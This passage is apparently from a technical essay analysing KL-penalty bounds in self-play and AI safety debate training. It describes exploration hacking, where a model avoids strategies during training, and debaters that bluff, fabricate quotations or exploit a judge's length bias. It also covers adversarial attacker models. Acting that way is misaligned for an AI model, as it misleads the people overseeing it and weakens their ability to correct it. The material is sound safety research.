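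Each win rate has a margin of error of up to 2.3 percentage points, so the margin for the gap is twice that. The bounds also refer to PaLM 2's preferences, but training used a smaller preference model, so part of each gap may come from differences between the two models.

None of the other models beat the best version of Nash-MD, but none were trained to. The model called "best response" was trained to maximize its payoff against the reference, not against Nash-MD, under the same KL penalty as the others. It beat the reference 94.3% of the time but lost to the best version of Nash-MD 83.7% of the time. The comparison did not include an unpenalized best response to a finished policy.

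An attack that needs little compute could reveal some of the training error. At the exact regularized equilibrium with τ = 0.008, an attacker who takes the best of 64 samples from the reference gains at most 0.025, so its win rate under the training preference model should be at most 52.5%. A reliably higher win rate would prove that training had stopped short of the equilibrium, but a lower one would not rule out a better attack.

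### Penalties that protect against a flawed judge

Tang, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *RSPO*, added different penalties to self-play. Their best combination for the model Mistral-7B had a weight of 0.5 on the usual KL divergence and 0.1 on the reversed one. (Their names are the other way around: they call the usual penalty "reverse KL" and the reversed one "forward KL".)

The penalty weights of 0.5 and 0.1 can't go directly into the bounds because they aren't temperatures on the payoff scale. The training loss multiplies the preference payoff by a separate constant η, and setting the loss's gradient to zero gives an effective temperature of the penalty weight divided by 2η.

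The main tests used standard benchmarks, including AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares a model's responses with a fixed baseline model's and can adjust for length, since judges tend to favor longer responses. After three rounds of training, the regularized model had an adjusted win rate of 35.4%, compared with 28.5% for self-play without a penalty. The gains were smaller for two other models, from 38.8% to 43.7% and from 50.5% to 51.8%. Continuing the unregularized training of Mistral-7B for up to nine rounds never raised its win rate above 29.2%.

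Tang and colleagues suspect that the unregularized model learned to exploit errors in the preference model, which had only 0.4 billion parameters. Staying near the reference kept responses closer to those the preference model could score accurately. This benefit comes from errors in the training payoff, so it would not appear in a game with known payoffs.

The main results don't include a duality gap or an attacker trained against the finished policy, but the benchmark's fixed baseline can be treated as an attacker. Without the length adjustment, the baseline beat the regularized Mistral model 61.7% of the time and the unregularized one 69.0% of the time after three rounds. The duality gaps under the benchmark judge's preferences are therefore at least 0.23 and 0.38, respectively. This doesn't prove that the regularized model is less exploitable, because a trained attacker might do much better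 against either one.

### Cooperative games and adaptive attackers

The Consensus Game of Jacob and colleagues uses the same kind of penalty to keep two cooperating players near a pretrained language model's judgments. A generator is told whether to give a correct or an incorrect answer and picks one from a finite list. A discriminator then guesses whether the answer was meant to be correct. Both players receive 1 if the guess is right, so neither has a reason to exploit the other. Without the penalty, which has a weight of 0.1 for each player, they could do equally well by agreeing to treat a false answer as correct. The experiments measured accuracy on question-answering tasks, not exploitability.

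*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) reports tests closer to the attacks in Go. One language model learns to write prompts that cause trouble for another, which learns to answer them safely. In tests against adaptive attackers, the frozen defender was more robust, but not immune. In the theoretical version, the defender has a separate policy for every prompt, and its best policy for a prompt doesn't depend on how often the attacker uses it. But a neural network learns mostly from its training prompts, so a new attacker may still succeed with prompts that the training attacker never tried.

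## What the bounds say about debates between language models

There are so many possible 1,500-token speeches that a bound based on their number gives no information at any practical temperature. A bound based on the total probability that the reference model assigns to winning speeches can still be useful, because it doesn't depend on how many there are. It limits how much an opponent can gain from arguments that the reference model produces occasionally, but an opponent may gain much more from arguments that the reference model almost never produces. Both bounds concern only what persuades the judge, which may differ from what is true.

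### Debate as a zero-sum game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a game in which two AI agents answer a question and then take turns making statements. A human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, and each agent maximizes its probability of winning. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) defines the payoffs similarly. One player's payoff is the probability that a verifier accepts the argument, and the other's is one minus that probability.

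According to Irving and colleagues, both agents try to tell the truth as convincingly as possible in every Nash equilibrium of this game. The proposal depends on their claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Even if they are right, the result applies only to the game without penalties. Training with a KL penalty leads to a different pair of policies, so it matters how much each debater could still gain by changing its policy.

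### One debate under each bound

Suppose each debater writes one speech of 1,500 tokens (words or word fragments) without seeing the other's. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000^1,500 possible speeches. The natural logarithm of this number is about 17,300, so at a temperature of τ = 0.05, the bound based on the number of actions limits a debater's shortfall to about 860. But no shortfall can exceed 1 when payoffs are between 0 and 1. Lowering the bound to 0.1 would require a temperature of about 0.000006.

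That calculation assumes a uniform reference, which would produce gibberish. A pretrained model puts most of its probability on plausible text. Suppose it gives the tokens of some winning speech a typical probability of 0.61, so that each token adds 0.5 nats to the divergence. A policy that always gives that speech then has a divergence of 750 nats from the reference, and the limit is 37.5. A limit of 0.1 would still require a temperature near 0.00013.

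This bound counts every choice of wording toward the attacker's KL divergence from the reference, although many wordings of a good argument would win just as well. At 0.5 nats per token, a single speech has a probability of about 2 × 10⁻³²⁶. If a thousandth of the reference's speeches win and all are about this unlikely, about 5 × 10³²² different speeches win. An attacker can draw from the reference until one of them comes up, and this strategy has a KL divergence of only ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9 nats.

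| What the bound charges for | Cost in nats | Limit at τ = 0.05 | Limit at τ = 0.01 | τ needed for a limit of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any sequence of 1,500 tokens, uniform reference | 17,269 | 863 | 173 | 0.000006 |
| One exact speech at 0.5 nats per token | 750 | 37.5 | 7.5 | 0.00013 |
| All winning replies, total mass 10⁻¹² | 27.6 | 1.4 | 0.28 | 0.0036 |
| All winning replies, total mass 0.001 | 6.9 | 0.35 | 0.07 | 0.014 |

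If the two trained debaters are evenly matched, each wins half the debates on average. With a winning mass of 0.001, an attacker could then win at most 85% of debates at τ = 0.05 and at most 57% at τ = 0.01. The duality gap is the sum of both sides' shortfalls, so its limits are twice those in the table when the same KL penalties apply to both sides.

Shorter speeches tighten the cruder bounds, but not enough to make them useful. Kenton and colleagues limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words. For a 150-word critique, which is roughly 200 tokens, the bound from counting sequences is 115 at τ = 0.05. The bound based on reference mass depends on how many unlikely choices an argument requires. An idea that appears in one in a thousand of the reference policy's speeches contributes 6.9 nats, whatever the length of the speech, and ten independent ideas this rare contribute 69.

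The debaters in that study also reasoned privately before writing the text that the judge saw. If a KL penalty covers the private tokens, 10,000 of them add 115,000 nats to the log of the number of possible sequences, but nothing to the KL bound based on reference mass, because the winning set can include every output whose visible part wins.

When debaters take several turns, the penalties for their unlikely choices add up across speeches, and the duality gap is at most τ times the sum of both players' penalties. One player's shortfall can exceed that player's share of this bound. But in a symmetric debate where both sides use the same policy, the two shortfalls are equal, so each is at most half the bound.

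### Which opponents the bounds cover

The bounds are most useful against an attacker who samples speeches from the reference model and keeps the most persuasive one. At τ = 0.01, this attacker gains at most 0.03 by picking the best of 64 samples and at most 0.13 by picking the best of a million. Kenton and colleagues describe work by Gould and colleagues (2026) that used this method, best-of-n selection, as a stand-in for debate training.

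One can also ask how common winning replies must be for the bound to guarantee a shortfall of at most 0.1:

| τ | Required share of the reference's speeches |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 13.5% |
| 0.02 | 0.7% |
| 0.01 | 1 in 22,000 |
| 0.005 | 1 in 500 million |

An attacker trained by reinforcement learning can easily leave this range. A slight change of style that adds 0.08 nats of KL divergence per token adds 120 nats over 1,500 tokens. At τ = 0.01, a divergence of 120 nats allows a gain of up to 1.2, so the bound rules out nothing if the attack works only with that style.

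Such attacks are dangerous because a debater may never encounter them in training. Suppose a type of reply has a reference probability of 10⁻¹² and would earn 0.5 more than the usual replies. At τ = 0.05, the penalized opponent multiplies the reply's odds by e¹⁰ ≈ 22,000, so it appears only about once in 50 million debates. At τ = 0.01, the multiplier is about 5 × 10²¹, so the penalized opponent would use the reply in nearly every debate until the defender adapted.

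### Estimating how common winning replies are

Applying the bound requires a minimum for the mass of winning replies. Ordinary sampling provides one only if some of the samples win. If 10 of 10,000 speeches sampled from the reference win, the mass is about 0.001, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.0005 to 0.0018. This uncertainty has little effect on the bound, which depends on the logarithm of the mass. At τ = 0.05, the bound is between 0.32 and 0.38.

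If none of the 10,000 speeches wins, the mass on winning speeches is probably below 0.0003. It might be 10⁻⁵, 10⁻⁵⁰ or zero, so the sample puts no useful limit on exploitability. Sampling therefore gives a useful limit only when winning replies are common enough to be a familiar problem.

Deciding which replies count as winning is similarly difficult. The bound concerns replies whose payoff, averaged over the opponent's speeches, is close to that of the best possible reply. Payoffs can't exceed 1, so a reply that earns 0.95 is within 0.05 of the best. But if the best sampled reply earns 0.6, there may be a far better one that the reference almost never produces.

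Language models can calculate the exact probability of any text, but adding up the probabilities of known winning speeches only slightly reduces the KL divergence needed to give one of them. If each speech alone requires 750 nats, a collection of a million still requires 736 nats.

A trained attacker can provide a much better estimate. Let p be the total probability that the reference gives to winning replies. Any policy that always gives winning replies has a KL divergence K from the reference of at least ln(1/p), so p is at least e⁻ᴷ. K can be estimated by sampling speeches from the attacker and averaging the log of the ratio of each speech's probability under the attacker to its probability under the reference. This doesn't require sampling a rare speech from the reference. If an attacker always wins and has a divergence of 20 nats, p is at least 2 × 10⁻⁹. Finding a winning reply by sampling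 from the reference might take 500 million attempts.

The same measurement can reveal incomplete training. In a debate with one simultaneous speech per side, an attacker with a divergence of 20 nats can gain at most 0.2 against the exact regularized equilibrium at τ = 0.01. If it gains 0.4, either the debaters have not reached the equilibrium or the actual temperature is not 0.01.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) suggests two procedures that could supply such evidence, best-of-n sampling from a trusted model and further training of one debater while the other stays frozen. Both are meant to detect exploration hacking, in which a model avoids certain strategies during training so that training won't reinforce them. If the reference model already avoids these strategies, it assigns them very little probability, so samples from it would miss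 them and the KL penalty would discourage the debaters from learning them. An attacker that starts from a different model might be more likely to find them.

### The temperature in actual debate training

A paper's KL coefficient can differ greatly from τ when the reward is rescaled. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) used β = 0.5 but multiplied the reward, the judge's confidence, by γ = 7. Without that scaling, a temperature of 0.5 on a payoff scale from 0 to 1 would keep debaters very close to the reference.

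Their method is a variant of direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of speeches. The main part of the loss is smallest when β ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) equals γr(y) plus a constant, where π is the trained policy and r(y) is the reward for speech y. Solving for π gives the softmax form with

τ = β/γ = 0.5/7 ≈ 0.071.

(A small additional term in the loss favors the better speech in each pair, so the match isn't exact.)

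In these debates, two copies of an eight-billion-parameter model defended different answers to a question about a short story. Each gave two speeches, and the judge could see only the passages they quoted. Since each side is equally likely to defend the correct answer, evenly matched debaters earn 0.5 on average, and an attacker can gain at most 0.5. At τ = 0.071, the bound limits this gain to 0.33 if winning replies have a probability mass of 1%, but it is uninformative if their mass is below about 0.09%.

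The trained model won 82.5% of its debates against the supervised model it started from, and the judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points. The tournament included only checkpoints from the same training process, so its results don't measure how well the final model would do against an opponent trained to exploit it.

Reward normalization can also change τ, much as advantage normalization did in the experiments by Rudolph and colleagues. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm for language models, usually divides rewards by their standard deviation across several responses to the same prompt. A KL coefficient of 0.05 then corresponds to a τ of 0.025 if the standard deviation is 0.5, and 0.0025 if it is 0.05. As in those experiments, the standard deviation changes during training, so the debaters may have no fixed regularized game to solve.

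Averaging the KL penalty over tokens while leaving the judge's reward unchanged can have an even larger effect. For speeches of 1,500 tokens, a coefficient of 0.05 would then correspond to a temperature of about 0.00003, and even the bound that counts every sequence would be 0.58.

Some training methods have no KL penalty, such as DAPO (2025), an open-source method for training reasoning models. Without the penalty, the bias that the bounds measure disappears, but training error may remain and the equilibrium may no longer be unique. The starting model can also still matter a lot. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) analyzes a simplified form of training with one player and finds that without the penalty, the policy collapses onto the valid strategies that were most likely at the start. If debate training behaves similarly, rare arguments could stay rare even without a KL penalty.

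Kenton and colleagues used a proprietary algorithm and report no KL coefficient, so τ can't be calculated for their debates. Their results suggest that the starting policy had limited influence. They told some critics to confirm correct solutions and others to present the strongest case against every solution, and both kinds learned to attack and nitpick. If there was a KL penalty toward the starting model with the same prompt, baseless objections should have incurred a larger penalty for the first group. The reward evidently outweighed any such difference, as one would expect at a low temperature or without a penalty.

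The bounds also assume a fixed reference. If training periodically replaces it with the latest model, researchers must remeasure the mass of winning replies under the new reference.

### Whether training reaches the equilibrium

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. One of the main claims in the debate-based safety case by Buhl and colleagues is that training has reached an approximate global equilibrium. They divide this claim into three parts: efficient equilibrium policies exist, training has settled, and the debaters have settled at a global equilibrium rather than a local one. The last part requires guarantees against exploration hacking, which they regard as an unsolved problem.

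With a KL penalty, even perfect training would leave an error of up to τ times the relevant KL divergences. A safety case would have to include both this error and any remaining training error when estimating how far the debaters may be from equilibrium.

Kenton and colleagues looked for signs of convergence by pairing each debater with opponents from slightly earlier and later in training. The critic seemed to stop improving after about 25% of training and the model proposing solutions after about 40%, with no clear cycles, which suggests that training had settled. But an opponent from a nearby checkpoint is unlikely to be a best response, so the test doesn't show how large the shortfalls were.

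Guan and Hou (2026) had much less success in *When Debate Fails*. They trained models with one to eight billion parameters in a debate where one player, the prover, splits a claim into smaller claims and the other, the estimator, judges how likely each is to be true. The prover learned through GRPO with a KL penalty toward its base model, while the estimator learned from correct labels.

The prover's KL divergence stayed almost flat and its average reward was mostly zero or negative. The estimator's accuracy fluctuated around 60%. A very high temperature or a reward too noisy to learn from could keep the prover this close to its reference. The paper does not give the penalty's coefficient, which would help distinguish these explanations.

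Guan and Hou attribute the debaters' failure to learn to a structural mismatch between the incentives and gradient-based training. Their experiments are too limited to establish this, because the models were small, the debates were shallow, and the smaller claims often had little to do with the original one. The results do show that debaters can fail to learn even when the rules of the game have good theoretical properties.

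Most of the theory gives little help with this problem. *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (2023) shows how players can keep their regret low in extremely large games, but they need an oracle that can optimize over the possible strategies. Ordinary training of a language model isn't guaranteed to find the best speech. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) notes that debates with polynomially many rounds can certify answers to any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. It argues that research should focus on learning, and not only on which answers a debate can certify.

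### When a small error is still too large

Some debate protocols need a far smaller duality gap than 0.1. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) introduced the protocol that Guan and Hou tried to implement. The protocol addresses obfuscated arguments, in which a false claim depends on many smaller claims and neither debater can find the wrong one.

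The prover, Alice, answers a question and splits the argument for her answer into smaller claims. The estimator, Bob, gives each claim a probability of being true. Alice then picks a claim whose probability she thinks is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that claim. After d levels, human judgment settles the last claim. Alice earns more if she correctly identifies the direction of Bob's errors. If she can't tell where the flaw in her own argument is, she can't reliably show that Bob's probabilities are wrong.

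The protocol requires arguments that aren't too sensitive to errors in any of their parts. If each smaller claim has at most a probability δ of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a probability sδ of being wrong, where s is a stability constant (ρ in the paper). For example, suppose two thirds of studies find that a drug works, and the conclusion follows the majority. Reversing it would mean overturning a quarter of the favorable studies, so s is 4.

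Rewards grow by a factor of s at each level so that Alice can recover any earlier losses by exposing Bob's mistakes later. As a result, the initial answer counts for very little in the total payoff. Total payoffs range from −1 to 1, but an honest Alice is guaranteed an average of only 1/s^(d+1), which is 0.0039 when s = 4 and d = 3.

If Alice gains only 0.0039 from giving the correct answer, a KL penalty can easily outweigh that gain. Training multiplies the odds of the correct answer by only e^(0.0039/0.05) ≈ 1.08 at τ = 0.05, compared with about 50 at τ = 0.001.

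Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Alice answers correctly with probability above 1 − 5ε if neither player can gain more than ε/s^(d+1) in an equilibrium where Alice commits to her strategy first. They also assume that Alice can nearly always find a stable argument and answer all the smaller claims. With ε = 0.05, s = 4 and d = 3, that limit on gains is about 0.0002, and the theorem guarantees only 75% accuracy.

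The same proof gives a direct link to the duality gap. If Alice is often wrong, Bob has a strategy that holds her payoff down, while Alice has an honest strategy that earns at least about 0.0039 against any estimator. At least one of them could therefore gain by switching. For deterministic strategies, which the theorem covers, the steps of the proof give

error rate ≤ 3ε + s^(d+1) × duality gap.

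In this example, a duality gap of 0.0002 adds about five percentage points to the possible error rate. If each player's best deviation has a total KL divergence of 6.9 nats, the general argument guarantees a gap this small only at temperatures of about 0.000014 or lower. A higher temperature may also work if honest strategies are clearly better than the alternatives, since the gap can then fall exponentially. But a debate with a small duality gap on a scale from 0 to 1 may still give Alice almost no incentive to answer correctly.

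### Persuading the judge and telling the truth

All of these calculations treat the judge's verdict as the payoff. Suppose a critic can persuade the judge by inventing an error, whatever the other debater writes. At the Nash equilibrium, the critic invents an error and wins every time. Neither debater can gain by changing strategy, so the duality gap is zero, but the verdict contains no information about the answer.

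In preliminary experiments by Kenton and colleagues without word limits, the critic's speeches grew much longer, and the critic won on almost all prompts by exploiting the judge's preference for long arguments. The researchers believe training will probably lead debaters to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them.

With word limits, debate improved accuracy on mathematics problems. The best validation accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% when one model tried to persuade the judge without an opponent and 77.3% when the model learned from correct answers. The judge also remained better at recognizing correct solutions. But when the judge was weaker, critics often bluffed and made up quotations. Fabrication sometimes earned them a higher payoff, so winning these debates doesn't show that a critic was honest.

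A lower temperature can make this problem worse. Suppose a misleading argument has a reference probability of one in a million and raises a debater's payoff by 0.5. At τ = 0.05, the debater uses it about 2% of the time. At τ = 0.01, the debater uses it almost always if the opponent has no effective reply. The debater is then closer to optimal play and harder to exploit in the judged game, but much less honest.

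Better judges would help. Buhl and colleagues focus on systematic errors, such as human biases that debaters can learn to exploit, because they expect random errors to average out during training. In their safety case, the quality of human judgment is a separate claim that needs its own evidence. They also point out that a debater might use a word in different senses in different parts of an argument, so a judge who sees only one part could assess it correctly and still accept a false conclusion.

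The bounds can say more about honesty if the rules give honest debaters a strategy that works against everyone. Suppose certain honest speeches win with a probability of at least c whatever the opponent argues, and the reference gives these speeches a total mass p. If each side speaks once without seeing the other's speech, the honest side's average payoff at the regularized equilibrium is at least

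c − τ ln(1/p).

This follows because that side could always draw from those speeches, with a KL divergence of ln(1/p) nats. With c = 0.9 and p = 0.01, the honest side earns at least 0.67 at τ = 0.05 and 0.85 at τ = 0.01. If p is one in a million, the guarantees fall to 0.21 and 0.76.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* proves that suitable strategies exist for certain problems, including one with this kind of guarantee for a player who defends a correct answer. The proof specifies how the verifier decides, so the guarantee may not hold when an ordinary language model is the judge. The proof also doesn't show that a pretrained model would produce those strategies with any reasonable probability.

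### Using the bounds to plan larger debates

The bounds can still help people decide what to change as debates get longer and models more capable. Making winning replies a thousand times rarer adds 6.9τ to the limit on a debater's shortfall, or 0.07 at τ = 0.01. If their mass falls from 0.001 to 10⁻¹², τ must be four times smaller to keep the same limit. With exact payoffs, the known training guarantees then require roughly four times as many updates. With noisy payoffs, the number of updates can rise faster.

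Doubling the length of a speech doesn't change the bound on exploitability if the extra length only adds ways to word the same argument. But if winning then takes twice as many unlikely ideas, a successful attacker's KL divergence from the reference policy must also double. Researchers could therefore learn more from measuring this divergence in successful attackers than from counting tokens.

Changing the reference may be easier than lowering the temperature. If an attacker has found replies that always win but that the original reference almost never produces, one can build a new reference that uses the attacker's policy for 1% of speeches and the original reference for the other 99%. The winning replies then have probability at least 1%, and the attacker's policy has a KL divergence from the new reference of at most about 4.6 nats per speech. For any other policy, the divergence rises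 by at most about 0.01 nats per speech.

If these replies still win against the defender at the new equilibrium, an attacker can gain at most 0.046 from them at τ = 0.01. The defender may also develop a different weakness as it adapts, which happened to KataGo when its developers trained it against known attacks. Researchers would then have to train a new attacker against the new defender and update the reference again.

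Researchers could check whether the bounds are useful by training the same debaters at several temperatures τ. At each temperature, they would freeze the debaters, train an attacker without the KL penalty, and record its gain and its divergence from the reference. Near the regularized equilibrium of a symmetric debate, the gain should be at most τ times the divergence. If attackers gain more than that at low temperatures, lowering τ further is unlikely to help until training improves.
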